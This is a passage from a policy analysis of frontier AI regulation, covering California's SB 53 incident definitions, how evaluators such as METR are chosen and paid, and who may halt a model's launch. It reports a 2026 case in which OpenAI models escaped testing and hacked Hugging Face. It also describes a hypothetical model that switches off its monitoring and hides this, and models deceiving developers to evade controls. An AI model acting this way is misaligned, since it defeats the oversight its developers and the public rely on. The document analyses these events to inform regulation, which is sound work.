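- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

The numbers came from negotiation. An earlier version set the threshold at more than 100 people, according to a California Assembly analysis. No one can show scientifically that 50 is the right number, but a company can plan around it. The "single incident" condition can exclude large losses spread across many attacks. If a model stole $2 million from each of a thousand businesses in unrelated attacks, the losses would total $2 billion, but no single attack would come near the threshold.

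As a trigger for planning, the definition works reasonably well. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and a risk exists before anyone is hurt. The trouble comes when the act uses the same idea to decide which events a company must report. A "critical safety incident" is any of the following:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned), or changing or copying them, if this "results in death or bodily injury"
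- "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk"
- "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury"
- a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around its controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk"

Only the item on deception can apply when nobody has been harmed. So if criminals copied the weights of the most capable model in the world, its developer would have no duty to tell the state until someone was injured. The legislature did this deliberately. A California Assembly analysis of the final amendments lists a change that limited some kinds of incident "to those that actually result in harm".

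The act is fairly precise, but it leaves important terms such as "loss of control" and "deceptive techniques" undefined, even though it defines "property" and "affiliate". Its 15-day reporting period begins when the developer discovers an incident, so the developer has little reason to look hard for incidents. Anthropic's framework would also start the period when a developer learns facts that should lead it to reasonably believe an incident has happened.

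### Which incidents a company would have to report

The definition faced its first serious test within a year, in 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped from testing and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. SB 53 didn't cover the hack, and Scott Wiener, who wrote the act as a state senator, called that a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

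The models evaded control and carried out a cyberattack, which are two of the kinds of conduct in the act's description of catastrophic risk. But there were no reported deaths or injuries, and nothing suggests a billion dollars in damage, so the only remaining item in the definition that might apply is deception. To use it, the state would have to show that the models had deceived OpenAI rather than just getting past its controls, that the test wasn't designed to bring out such behaviour, and that the episode demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An official could perhaps make that case, but a company's lawyer could argue against it about as easily.

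The table shows how SB 53 and three looser definitions apply to the hack and two invented events. The last column is the sample rule used earlier to illustrate the eight questions. That rule requires a developer to report if its model enters a computer system without permission.

| Event | SB 53 | Anthropic's framework | OpenAI's blueprint | Rule on unauthorised entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models escape testing and hack Hugging Face (real) | No | Probably not | Depends on what "deployed" means | Yes |
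| A thief copies a released model's weights and nobody is hurt (invented) | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| During routine coding at the developer, a model switches off its monitoring and hides this (invented) | Only if it demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk | Same as SB 53 | Probably, if internal use counts as deployment | No |

Anthropic's definition improves on California's less than it seems to. It usefully drops the injury requirement for stolen weights, but it keeps California's wording on deception almost unchanged and still requires death or bodily injury before a loss of control counts. So Anthropic's framework would probably not have required a report of the best-known loss of control so far, even though the company asks for stronger regulation than other developers do.

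OpenAI's definition is loose in most respects and could still have missed OpenAI's own incident. It covers "dangerous model behavior", which obviously describes hacking another company. But it applies only to incidents "involving deployed models", and a model that is still in testing doesn't easily fit that description. OpenAI refers elsewhere in the blueprint to "internal deployments", so it may have meant to include models that staff use before release. A definition of "deployed" would settle this. SB 53 has one, but that would make things worse here, because it excludes giving a model to an outside party mainly to develop or evaluate it. (Khan points out another gap, which is that developers of open-weight models can't observe incidents once other people are running the weights.)

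The rule on unauthorised entry clearly covers the real hack but neither of the invented events. A precise rule depends on how well its author predicts what will go wrong. A better incident law would list several such events, each with its own test, and add a general clause for anything the list leaves out.

Looser definitions face the same objection CISA heard, that officials will be overwhelmed by trivial reports. The objection deserves some weight, since AI agents take enormous numbers of actions and some will access things they shouldn't. But a state office that receives reports from a handful of developers can handle them much more easily than an agency that receives them from 16 sectors. Requiring a short first notice, and a longer report only for serious cases, would reduce the burden further. SB 53 already lets developers amend a report after filing it and exempts the reports from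 public-records requests, so a company can report a near miss without making it public.

The hack changed some positions. In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, quotes the company as saying that the act should "be amended to expand safeguards". In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new AI safety rules, a decision that Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, attributes to alarm over rogue AI incidents. So lawmakers and companies can revise a bad definition fairly quickly once it fails in public, which is some comfort when a hack does limited damage but not much for the kind of event that the act is mainly about.

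### The case for leaving terms open

There are decent reasons not to define everything in advance. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow set out the usual analysis in *Rules versus Standards* (1992). A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, and a ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard. Kaplow argued that the main difference is timing, because lawmakers work out what a rule requires before people act, while courts work out much of what a standard requires afterwards.

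A rule takes more work to write than a standard, because lawmakers have to research the question first, but it is easier to follow and apply. Under a standard, every driver has to guess what a judge will think, and every judge has to decide from scratch. Rules therefore make sense for conduct that is common and fairly uniform, like driving, where the work of writing one is spread over millions of cases, while standards make more sense for conduct that is rare and varies a lot.

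For frontier AI this cuts both ways. AI catastrophes would be rare and probably unlike each other, and only a few companies, all with large legal departments, would have to interpret the standard. Those facts favour leaving the terms open. On the other hand, stolen weights and break-ins by AI agents are likely to be more frequent and more alike, so it would pay to write rules for them. There's also a problem with timing. A court can decide after a car crash that the driver was going too fast, and other drivers will learn from the decision. Waiting for a court to say what "severe risk" meant is a poor plan if the case would follow a catastrophe. (The prospect of a lawsuit could still make companies careful in advance, but it works less well when they can't predict the outcome.)

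Amodei makes a related argument, that Anthropic's early proposals were weaker because nobody yet knew what form the risks would take. The Hugging Face hack gives this some support, since it was the first prominent case and the detailed definition California's legislators wrote in 2025 didn't cover it. But the hack fell outside the definition because legislators had narrowed the text to events that cause harm, which is hard to blame on the difficulty of predicting AI. An earlier, broader version might have covered it.

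Precise rules also go out of date. The amount of computing that marks a dangerous model will change, and a revenue figure can be obsolete within a few years. However, numbers are the easiest part of a law to update. A legislature can replace a threshold of 10²⁶ operations in one sentence if it turns out to be too high, but it has no definition to update if nobody has said what "severe" means.

### Who fills in the terms, and by when

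An open standard can become enforceable if the law requires a named body to complete it by a set date, after public comment. Anthropic's proposal includes some of this. An agency would review at least once a year which developers the law covers, with input from industry, academia and civil society, and could keep guidance current through rulemaking. California's SB 53 also requires a yearly review, with the first due by 1 January 2027, but only of the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The review excludes the definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident, which didn't cover the Hugging Face hack. The Department of Technology can also only recommend changes, which the legislature may ignore.

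OpenAI wants institutions that "update standards over time", but doesn't specify a procedure for doing so. Khan notes that an agency revising binding requirements would have to give public notice and take comments. She thinks the omission hurts both the public and companies, because public consultation makes it harder for companies to influence the agency in private, and a predictable process lets them plan.

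CIRCIA had a named agency, a deadline and plenty of public comment, but the deadline passed without a rule, and no definition applied in the meantime. An AI statute could fix this by including a temporary definition. It could, for example, define a critical safety incident as any theft of a frontier model's weights, any unauthorised entry by a model into someone else's computer system, or any attempt by a model to disable or deceive its monitoring outside a test designed to provoke this. CAISI would have a year to publish a replacement, after taking public comments and with reasons for its choices. If it was late, the temporary definition would stay in force. Companies that found that definition too broad would then have a reason to help CAISI finish. Under CIRCIA, a company that dislikes the proposed rule benefits from delay.

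OpenAI proposes that CAISI develop its tests for recursive self-improvement (RSI) with frontier developers, among others, and rely partly on figures that the developers supply. Khan regards this as the most durable source of influence in the blueprint, more durable than the statute, because "whoever defines the RSI benchmark defines what counts as dangerous". A company could benefit without cheating by proposing tests that suit its own way of working, such as one that counts the code AI writes but not the experiments AI designs. A small agency might accept them for lack of an alternative.

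Excluding the companies isn't realistic, since most of the people who understand these systems work for them. Khan would let them contribute but require CAISI to publish its methods, have independent experts validate them, and keep the final say over the text. Developers would still supply much of the data, but they would have to defend their preferred tests in front of rivals and critics, who could point out what the tests leave out.

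## Choosing, licensing and paying the evaluators

Nearly every proposal has an "independent" evaluator run these tests. That evaluator might be testing a model, for instance by seeing whether it can break into a computer network without help, or auditing the developer, which means checking whether the company followed its own safety plan.

OpenAI's June blueprint separates testing from auditing. CAISI would do the testing, and each large developer would hire a third party every year to audit how it carried out its safety framework. Khan points out that the auditor would only check the company against its own framework. Nobody would check whether its public reports were complete or whether its redactions were justified.

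Auditing and testing also call for different people. A large accounting or consulting firm could probably learn to do much of the auditing, which requires access to records and staff, but testing requires researchers who know how a test can mislead. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports an example from Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face. An AI agent is a model plus the software around it, and better software can make a weaker model outperform a stronger one, so an evaluator who tests only the model could underestimate what the agent can do.

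METR, the nonprofit that Amodei gave as his example of an evaluator, started with testing. In an older post, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, it said it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or provided "meaningful oversight". Cotra (2026), a member of its staff, still thinks that talk of auditing is premature. Her personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. She would rather evaluators investigated the risks themselves and published as much of the evidence as they can.

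AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes the auditing of AI companies, is more optimistic. Its paper *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that an auditor do both jobs, verifying a company's claims and judging its systems and practices against outside standards. The paper sets out four levels of assurance, from an audit of one system over a limited period to continuous checking that should work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. Companies would know much more about what they had to do under a law that specified a level than under one that just required an "independent audit".

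### Three ways to arrange it

The table compares three common arrangements. For the third, it uses METR's current position at Anthropic.

| | Private firm hired by the developer | Government staff | Embedded evaluators (METR at Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects them | The developer | The agency | Anthropic |
| Who pays | The developer | Taxpayers, or a levy on developers | METR's donors; Anthropic supplies equipment, office space and free use of its models |
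| Access | Whatever the contract or statute lists | Whatever a statute compels; for now, whatever developers volunteer | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk teams |
| Who may publish | Depends on the contract or statute | The agency, within secrecy laws | METR, after Anthropic's redactions |
| Who can end it | The developer, by hiring someone else | Congress or the administration; for now, also the developer | Anthropic |

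"Embedded" only describes where the evaluators work, so these arrangements can overlap. A government could station its own staff inside a company, and a company could host evaluators from a firm it pays.

### Private firms that the developer pays

OpenAI's blueprint proposes an annual audit arranged the same way as audits of company accounts. Khan raises the usual objection, that the company being audited hires and pays the auditor. She also doubts that enough qualified firms exist. Because of that possible shortage, OpenAI needs CAISI to certify assessors and help build up the industry.

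The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, and that Politico published in October, has weak rules for evaluators. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and that a developer could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. They would not need a licence. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that they could certify themselves and that Commerce could never set standards for them. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, includes both standards and licensing.

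Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal think tank, predicted that evaluators would end up competing to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Suppose one evaluator wants six weeks and access to training records, while another wants two weeks and a set of documents. If both satisfy the law, a developer in a hurry has a reason to choose the second. The stricter evaluator then has to relax its demands or lose the business.

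The rule on fees doesn't prevent this, because it only bans payment that depends on the result. Ordinary auditors aren't paid by result either, but they still have a conflict of interest because they want the client to hire them again. Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books, earned about $25 million from auditing Enron in 2000 and another $27 million from other work for it. It stood to lose all of that income by falling out with Enron's management.

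Bond ratings offer a fairly clean comparison of two ways of paying evaluators. In the early 1970s, Moody's charged bond issuers, while Standard & Poor's still charged investors. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, found that Moody's gave higher ratings than Standard & Poor's to the same bonds in that period. The difference disappeared after Standard & Poor's started charging issuers in 1974.

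The best reply to Bullock is that some companies want a demanding evaluator, because an easy one won't impress customers and governments. Anthropic's choice of METR is some evidence for this. But a law also has to work for the least careful developer, which would look for a lenient evaluator. Randomly assigning assessors would be a good remedy. Anthropic's June framework considered it, but neither Hashim nor Stanciuc mentions it as part of the draft bill. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs promised to rewrite the bill's language on preemption and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other problems.

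Anthropic already works with Accenture, a large commercial firm, on evaluation. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) said that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in evaluation capacity. It also acknowledged that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way of funding them. Accenture also sells AI consulting, and in December 2025 it announced plans to train about 30,000 staff on Claude. A month after the evaluation deal, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) stated that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture, with a large business built on Claude, doesn't fit that description very well. It is big enough to survive losing Anthropic as a partner, but that doesn't guarantee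 its independence, since Andersen was also big enough to survive losing Enron, one of its thousands of clients.

### Government staff

Khan suggests that the government could do the assessments itself. She contrasts this with FedRAMP, the US programme that approves cloud services for federal use, in which the cloud company hires an accredited private assessor (a third-party assessment organisation, or 3PAO). The assessor tests the service against a published list of security controls, typically more than 300. A federal agency then reads the results and decides whether to authorise the service.

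FedRAMP uses private assessors because hundreds of cloud services need checking, too many for the government to check itself. Khan argues that this reason mostly disappears when there are only about five frontier developers. A government assessor might be quicker to set up than a certified industry. It would also be easier to keep independent, since no developer would be paying it, and it could work more easily with classified information about weapons and cyberattacks. She accepts that the workload could grow as companies produce more models and use more of them internally, and that a mix of public and private assessors would then be reasonable.

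FedRAMP's assessors also start with a finished checklist, while evaluators of frontier models are still working out what to test. This difference supports Khan's argument, because outsourcing is safer when the government can tell whether the contractor did the job properly.

Government staff are independent of the developer but not of the administration. ARI's complaint about officials holding up releases on unstated criteria would become more serious if the same officials also controlled the testing. Publishing the test methods would help, as would requiring staff scientists to sign and release their own findings.

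Government staff would also have ties to the industry, because CAISI would have to recruit people from frontier developers. Khan therefore thinks a revolving door is close to unavoidable. She wants rules on when staff must stand aside from a case and how long they must wait before moving between government and industry. OpenAI's blueprint recommends hiring from developers but includes no such rules.

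The current White House prefers that the industry find ways to police itself, according to Curi (2026) in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*. One official told her that AI executives "are not 12-year-olds" and could slow their own models down if they thought the situation was so dire. A November proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would instead put examiners inside AI companies. It cites as a precedent the Pentagon's practice of stationing staff in weapons manufacturers' plants to oversee the work as it happens.

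### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic announced its terms for METR on 15 October. Six METR employees have company equipment and space in Anthropic's offices, and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk teams do. METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic can't veto them. But Anthropic can require redactions within categories defined in advance, and EconoTimes notes that Anthropic also decides whether a passage falls into one. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish.

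METR had already been working at Anthropic since August on a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The study took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The resulting report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the material could help other developers move faster. METR had kept the right to disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

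A committee of the British House of Commons then asked Anthropic about the redactions. In a letter dated 4 December, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused to provide the unredacted report or the missing information (White, 2026). White accepted that this makes it "hard for others to verify METR's work".

Anthropic's reason is decent. If the hidden material would speed up competitors, publishing it would worsen the race that worries both Anthropic and METR. But the company with the most to lose from a bad report also has the final say on what counts as sensitive. Khan suggests a fix for developers' own transparency reports that would work here too. The regulator would get a complete copy in confidence, and someone other than the company would settle disputes about redactions. Anthropic could still keep its research from competitors.

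OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR and three other organisations:

- Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models
- Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for examining AI systems
- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models

Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication. A delay could matter as much as a redaction if a warning about a model came out after the model did. Using four evaluators means that OpenAI can't silence all criticism by falling out with one of them. On the other hand, a narrow scope for each could leave gaps that none of them is allowed to look into. (Goodfire has an unusual conflict, since Anthropic invested in it in 2025. An evaluator with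 a financial link to a competitor might be too harsh, or the public might suspect that it was.)

### The comparison with bank examiners

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replied that those supervisors are there only because the government requires them, and that this kind of monitoring doesn't work without official force and the threat of large fines. In his view, Anthropic's plan looks more like Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron.

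Outside evaluation of AI developers is very different from bank supervision. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, keeps examiners at the biggest ones. A bank can't choose its examiners, withhold documents from them or send them away, and it pays for them through a compulsory charge. Anthropic, by contrast, chose METR and can withdraw its access. Anthropic has signed a White House accord pledging to work with outside auditors or evaluators, but the pledge is voluntary. METR can publish its findings, which is one advantage it has over bank examiners, whose reports are mostly secret.

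The Andersen comparison is less convincing. Enron is a poor example of monitoring without legal force, because Andersen was a licensed firm doing an audit that federal law required. It better illustrates what happens when the client chooses and pays the monitor. METR takes no money from Anthropic, so the comparison applies more to the partnership with Accenture.

Legal authority does not guarantee that examiners will act, either. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the Federal Reserve reviewed its own supervision of the bank and found that supervisors had identified problems but had not done enough to get them fixed. The bank still had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it collapsed.

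Karpf's argument about pay is harder to answer. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and he expects evaluators to apply for jobs there eventually if they work beside its staff, have the same skills and earn a fifth as much. Even if they never apply, the possibility of working there gives them a reason to soften their criticism of the company.

### How independent METR is

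METR says that it is funded by donations and has never accepted funding from AI companies, although it uses a significant amount of free access to their models. It also refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, but the rule on its website doesn't mention people who own shares in a developer. In August, METR reported about $71 million in new commitments over six months, so it doesn't need Anthropic's money.

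METR's personal connections to AI companies are closer. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it shares a research centre with people from AI labs. Gyges praises METR for admitting this but thinks that, under the legal standard for accountants, METR would probably have to step aside from work on Anthropic. An accountant would generally have a conflict after living with or dating someone at the audited company. Curi reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face hack is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson told her that he joined after the investigation ended. She also mentions an Anthropic employee who left to work at METR.

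AI companies and safety officials reply that the field has always been small and that former lab employees are well suited to evaluating models. Both points are true, but they are also why there should be rules about when former employees must recuse themselves.

METR has published unwelcome findings despite these ties. In May, METR (2026) concluded that an Anthropic risk report didn't adequately support its own conclusion about AI that automates research. METR later issued an updated review in anticipation of changes to the report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

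METR also acknowledged in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that the need for good relations with companies had affected its work. It gave participants a "silent exit option", contested redactions only when it had a fairly strong case, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. METR stands by its conclusions, but an organisation with a legal right of entry would not have needed to make most of these concessions. Gyges's complaint that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at will therefore seems more serious than his complaint about friendships.

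### What happened when Gujarat changed who chose the auditor

The best evidence on how to fix these problems comes from factories in India. The state of Gujarat requires some polluting plants to have an outside audit every year. Each plant used to choose and pay its own auditor. The state already certified auditors and limited how many years in a row one could audit the same plant.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment on 473 of these plants, run with the state regulator. About half kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. A separate team went back to some plants without warning and repeated the measurements. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat measurements.

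Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit on particulate pollution, when the true figure was 59%. Many of their readings fell just under the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading complied. The plants also reduced their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction coming from the worst polluters. Gujarat has since adopted random assignment.

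This suggests that licensing alone would not answer Bullock, since Gujarat's auditors had certificates and still misreported on a huge scale. But the experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, pooled fees or repeat checks. The repeat checks also depended on there being a correct answer, which someone could find by measuring the smoke from a chimney again. If two teams disagree about whether a model is hiding its abilities, there may be no agreed measurement to settle it.

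### Applying the repairs to AI

Random assignment needs enough evaluators to choose from. If a regulator oversees five developers and has only two competent evaluators, drawing lots won't add much independence, and each company will soon know both evaluators well. The regulator could instead assign individuals from several organisations to a joint team, which would work with a smaller pool.

Pooled fees are easier. Developers would pay a compulsory levy, which the regulator would use to pay the evaluators. If the country needed 200 evaluators at $400,000 a year each, the salary Karpf mentions, they would cost $80 million, or $16 million for each of five developers. A company just above Anthropic's proposed threshold of $500 million in AI revenue would pay about 3% of that revenue, so the levy should probably rise with a company's size. A levy would also reduce the pay gap, which donations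 are unlikely to do for long.

Licensing is still worth having, because random assignment would be no use if anyone could join the pool. Licensing rules could cover competence and conflicts of interest now and add required methods as the science improves. Anthropic's draft bill would have prevented those additions by permanently barring Commerce from setting standards. Nat Purser of AVERI told Hashim that a law that preempts many state safety laws should at least create a federal regime "that can evolve in time". Strict licensing could also keep out the small nonprofits that currently know the most, if the rules favour firms with large compliance departments.

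Congress could borrow rules on rotation and cooling-off periods from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Under the act, the lead partner on a company's audit must step down after five years, and members of the audit team must wait a year before taking a senior financial job at the client. Five years is a very long time in AI, but an evaluator replaced every six months would barely have learned how the company works, so two years might be a sensible compromise. The levy could pay evaluators during the one-year wait, which would otherwise put off some recruits. Someone who leaves Anthropic for METR should also wait a year before evaluating Anthropic's models.

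Evaluators should also have a duty to report to the government. Anthropic's draft bill would require them to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent risk within 72 hours. This clause is useful, but "imminent" is a high standard. METR's finding that Anthropic's models might have crossed an early-warning threshold would not have met it, because METR also judged the risk to be low. A better duty would cover any finding that a company had crossed one of its own thresholds or obstructed the evaluator's work.

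A rule combining these pieces might have CAISI license evaluators, assign a team to each developer for two years and pay the team from the levy. The developer would have to give the team the same access as its own risk staff and couldn't dismiss it. The team would send its full report to CAISI and publish a redacted version, and CAISI would settle any dispute over the redactions. By 15 December, Anthropic plans to publish its own proposal on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. In that proposal, the company should state which of its current powers over METR it would give up.

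## Deciding who can stop a model

Suppose CAISI receives an evaluator's report two weeks before a launch. The new model can break into hospital networks, and users can get around its safeguards with a little effort. The developer thinks the tests were unrealistic and wants to launch on schedule. What happens next depends on who has the power to stop a model. The companies' proposals and recent events suggest four main designs:

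- Advice without a veto: CAISI recommends changes, and the developer decides whether to launch.
- Developer certification: the developer declares that the model meets the rules and launches it. The government can punish a false declaration.
- An agency order: the agency forbids the launch with immediate effect, and the developer can appeal.
- A court order: the agency has to convince a judge before it can stop anything.

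| | Advice without a veto | Developer certification | Agency order with appeal | Court order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burden of proof | None, since nobody can stop the launch | The government must later prove the declaration false | The agency states its grounds, and the developer has to get the order overturned | The agency must prove the danger to a judge first |
| Speed of a stop | Immediate if the developer agrees, otherwise never | As slow as an investigation | Hours or days | Days if the law allows emergency orders, otherwise months |
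| Default while the question is open | The model launches | The model launches | The model stays off the market | The model launches, unless a judge grants a temporary order |
| Likely error | A dangerous model launches despite a warning | A dangerous model launches because its developer was wrong about it | A safe model stays off the market, perhaps for political reasons | A dangerous model launches while lawyers argue |

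Whether a developer can release a model while its safety is still in dispute deserves more attention than it usually gets. Tests of frontier models rarely settle such disputes quickly, and a popular model can reach millions of people within days. If the model is open-weight, nobody can undo the release, so an order to stop it a month later would have very little effect.

### OpenAI's evaluation and its deadline

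OpenAI's June blueprint is the clearest case of a proposal that would let an evaluator give advice but not block a model's release. OpenAI wants Congress to require a CAISI evaluation of the most capable models before public release, covering what the model can do, how well its safeguards work and what risk remains. The developer would have to publish the findings and say how it had responded. The requirement would begin only once CAISI had "sufficient technical expertise and operational capacity", and OpenAI doesn't specify who would decide that.

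Khan calls the result "a well-funded government red team wired to a disclosure requirement" (a red team attacks a system to find its weaknesses). She thinks this would work for most risks, since a company that ignored a published warning would damage its reputation and perhaps face lawsuits. It is weakest for catastrophes, because neither a published warning nor a later lawsuit prevents one. But she also considers it legitimate to want to avoid putting a single government censor between a company and its customers.

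CAISI's advice might carry more force than the blueprint gives it. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which can restrict technology exports and did so for two Anthropic models in June. A developer that launched a model against CAISI's advice would have to consider how the rest of the department might respond. But the power to stop a model would then lie outside the process OpenAI describes, and would not come with that process's deadline or public findings.

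The deadline is the more unusual part of OpenAI's design. If CAISI doesn't finish in time because of "bandwidth, hardware, personnel, or other constraints", the developer may deploy without penalty, so the requirement weakens as CAISI's workload grows.

Suppose five developers each release four models a year that qualify for evaluation, and CAISI has two teams that each take six weeks per evaluation. Working all year without a break, the teams complete about 17 of the 20 evaluations, so three models launch unevaluated. A third team would raise CAISI's capacity to 26, enough for all 20. If that team had ten people earning $400,000 each, its salaries would total $4 million a year. Khan estimates that a House draft bill implied about $100 million a year for CAISI, so it could probably afford the team. She thinks finding the experts and setting up classified computing would be harder.

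The yearly average also doesn't account for months when several models need evaluation at once. If all five developers finished a model at the same time and the deadline were eight weeks, CAISI's two teams would complete two evaluations by then, and the other three models would launch without one.

Khan suggests a limited extension instead of automatic permission. With six more weeks, CAISI would complete four of the five evaluations. But an extension wouldn't fix a permanent staff shortage. With two teams and 20 models a year, the queue would grow by almost three models annually, adding about eight weeks to the wait, so a six-week extension would be too short before the first year ended. Congress would need to provide both extra time for busy periods and enough staff for normal ones.

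US merger law offers a useful way to write the extension. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and then wait, usually for 30 days. If officials ask for more documents, the final waiting period doesn't start until the companies supply them. Once it ends, they can merge unless the government sues. A similar rule for AI would pause the deadline whenever a developer owed CAISI access or answers. Under OpenAI's version, a developer could benefit from replying slowly, because "other constraints" is broad enough to cover a delay the developer caused.

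Extensions would make customers wait longer for models that turned out to be harmless. OpenAI is right that CAISI shouldn't re-evaluate every small update, and the blueprint calls for clear thresholds for when a new version needs another evaluation. Even with an extension, the developer could launch after a bad result, but there would be a result, and the developer would have to answer it publicly.

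### Letting developers certify themselves

Google's plan for FARO, its proposed industry-funded regulator, relies on developers certifying themselves. Certification has a smaller role in Anthropic's June framework, which would have developers certify each year that they had complied with their own safety frameworks, with civil penalties for "material misrepresentation".

Certification is fast and needs few officials. Its main weakness is that a developer can be wrong without misrepresenting anything. If a developer sincerely but wrongly believes that its model can't help anyone build a biological weapon, the certificate may still be truthful about what the developer did and believed. Penalties for lying discourage fraud but do little about overconfidence, which is probably the more common problem among people who have spent a year building something.

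Carmakers in the United States certify their own vehicles, and the government can order a recall if a vehicle is defective. This works fairly well because the standards describe specific tests and owners can bring their cars in for repair. Frontier AI has few agreed tests, and a developer can't recall copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

Aviation shows that giving an agency the power to act immediately doesn't guarantee speed either. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, which then crashed twice within five months, killing 346 people. The FAA could have grounded the plane at any time, but did so only three days after the second crash, when many other countries already had.

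Certification might still suit minor updates to a model that CAISI has already evaluated. The developer would certify that the new version was no more capable in the dangerous areas, and CAISI would check a sample. That would leave CAISI's teams free for the models most likely to need stopping.

### An agency order in practice

The US government has already stopped a frontier model, using a law written for other purposes. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that on 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from two of its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no way to limit Fable 5 to US citizens, so it switched off both models for everyone. According to the law firm HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), this was the first time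 the government had used export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models. The government let a small group of vetted users back into Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic cooperated and did not challenge the controls in court.

An agency order can take effect within about a day, and the government can withdraw it within three weeks. No other design in the table could have worked that quickly without the developer's agreement.

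The process was much worse than the speed. Just Security, a law and policy site, noted that the government hadn't published the order, the reason for it or its legal basis. Anthropic said the government was worried about ways of bypassing the models' safety controls, and that the weaknesses were minor and common to other companies' models. If so, the government had singled out one developer for a problem that many shared, but outsiders couldn't check this because they couldn't read the order.

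Less than two weeks earlier, the White House had issued an executive order on AI stating that it didn't authorise mandatory licensing. Groups that disagree about how much to regulate AI criticised the way the administration had acted. The left-leaning Center for American Progress called the export controls a stark contradiction of the order and argued that the administration's steps amounted to a de facto licensing regime. The newsletter Hyperdimensional argued that, on paper, Anthropic should have felt free to release Fable without asking anyone. The libertarian Cato Institute objected that the decision seemed disconnected from any reasoned and transparent process, and wanted Congress to pass a framework.

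In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, members of Congress also noted that the action concerned a single model but raised questions for the whole American AI industry. Other developers planning launches that month had to guess whether the same would happen to them.

Most of these complaints are about missing procedure, which a statute could supply by listing the grounds for an order, requiring written reasons and giving the developer a quick appeal. The complaint that officials might abuse even a clearly defined power is harder to resolve, and it shaped Anthropic's next proposal.

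### How Anthropic's idea became a draft bill

In June, Amodei compared frontier models to cars, airplanes and drugs, and proposed the FAA as the best guide for regulating them. He wanted releases "blocked or reversed" if models failed to meet high standards, along with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Anthropic's accompanying framework falls short of the FAA comparison. An aircraft maker has to show that a new design is safe before an airline can fly passengers in it, whereas under the framework the agency would have to find that the developer had done something wrong.

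Anthropic listed four violations that could justify action:

- The developer hasn't completed and published the required reports and evaluations.
- The evaluator wasn't qualified or sufficiently disinterested.
- The evaluator didn't have enough time or access.
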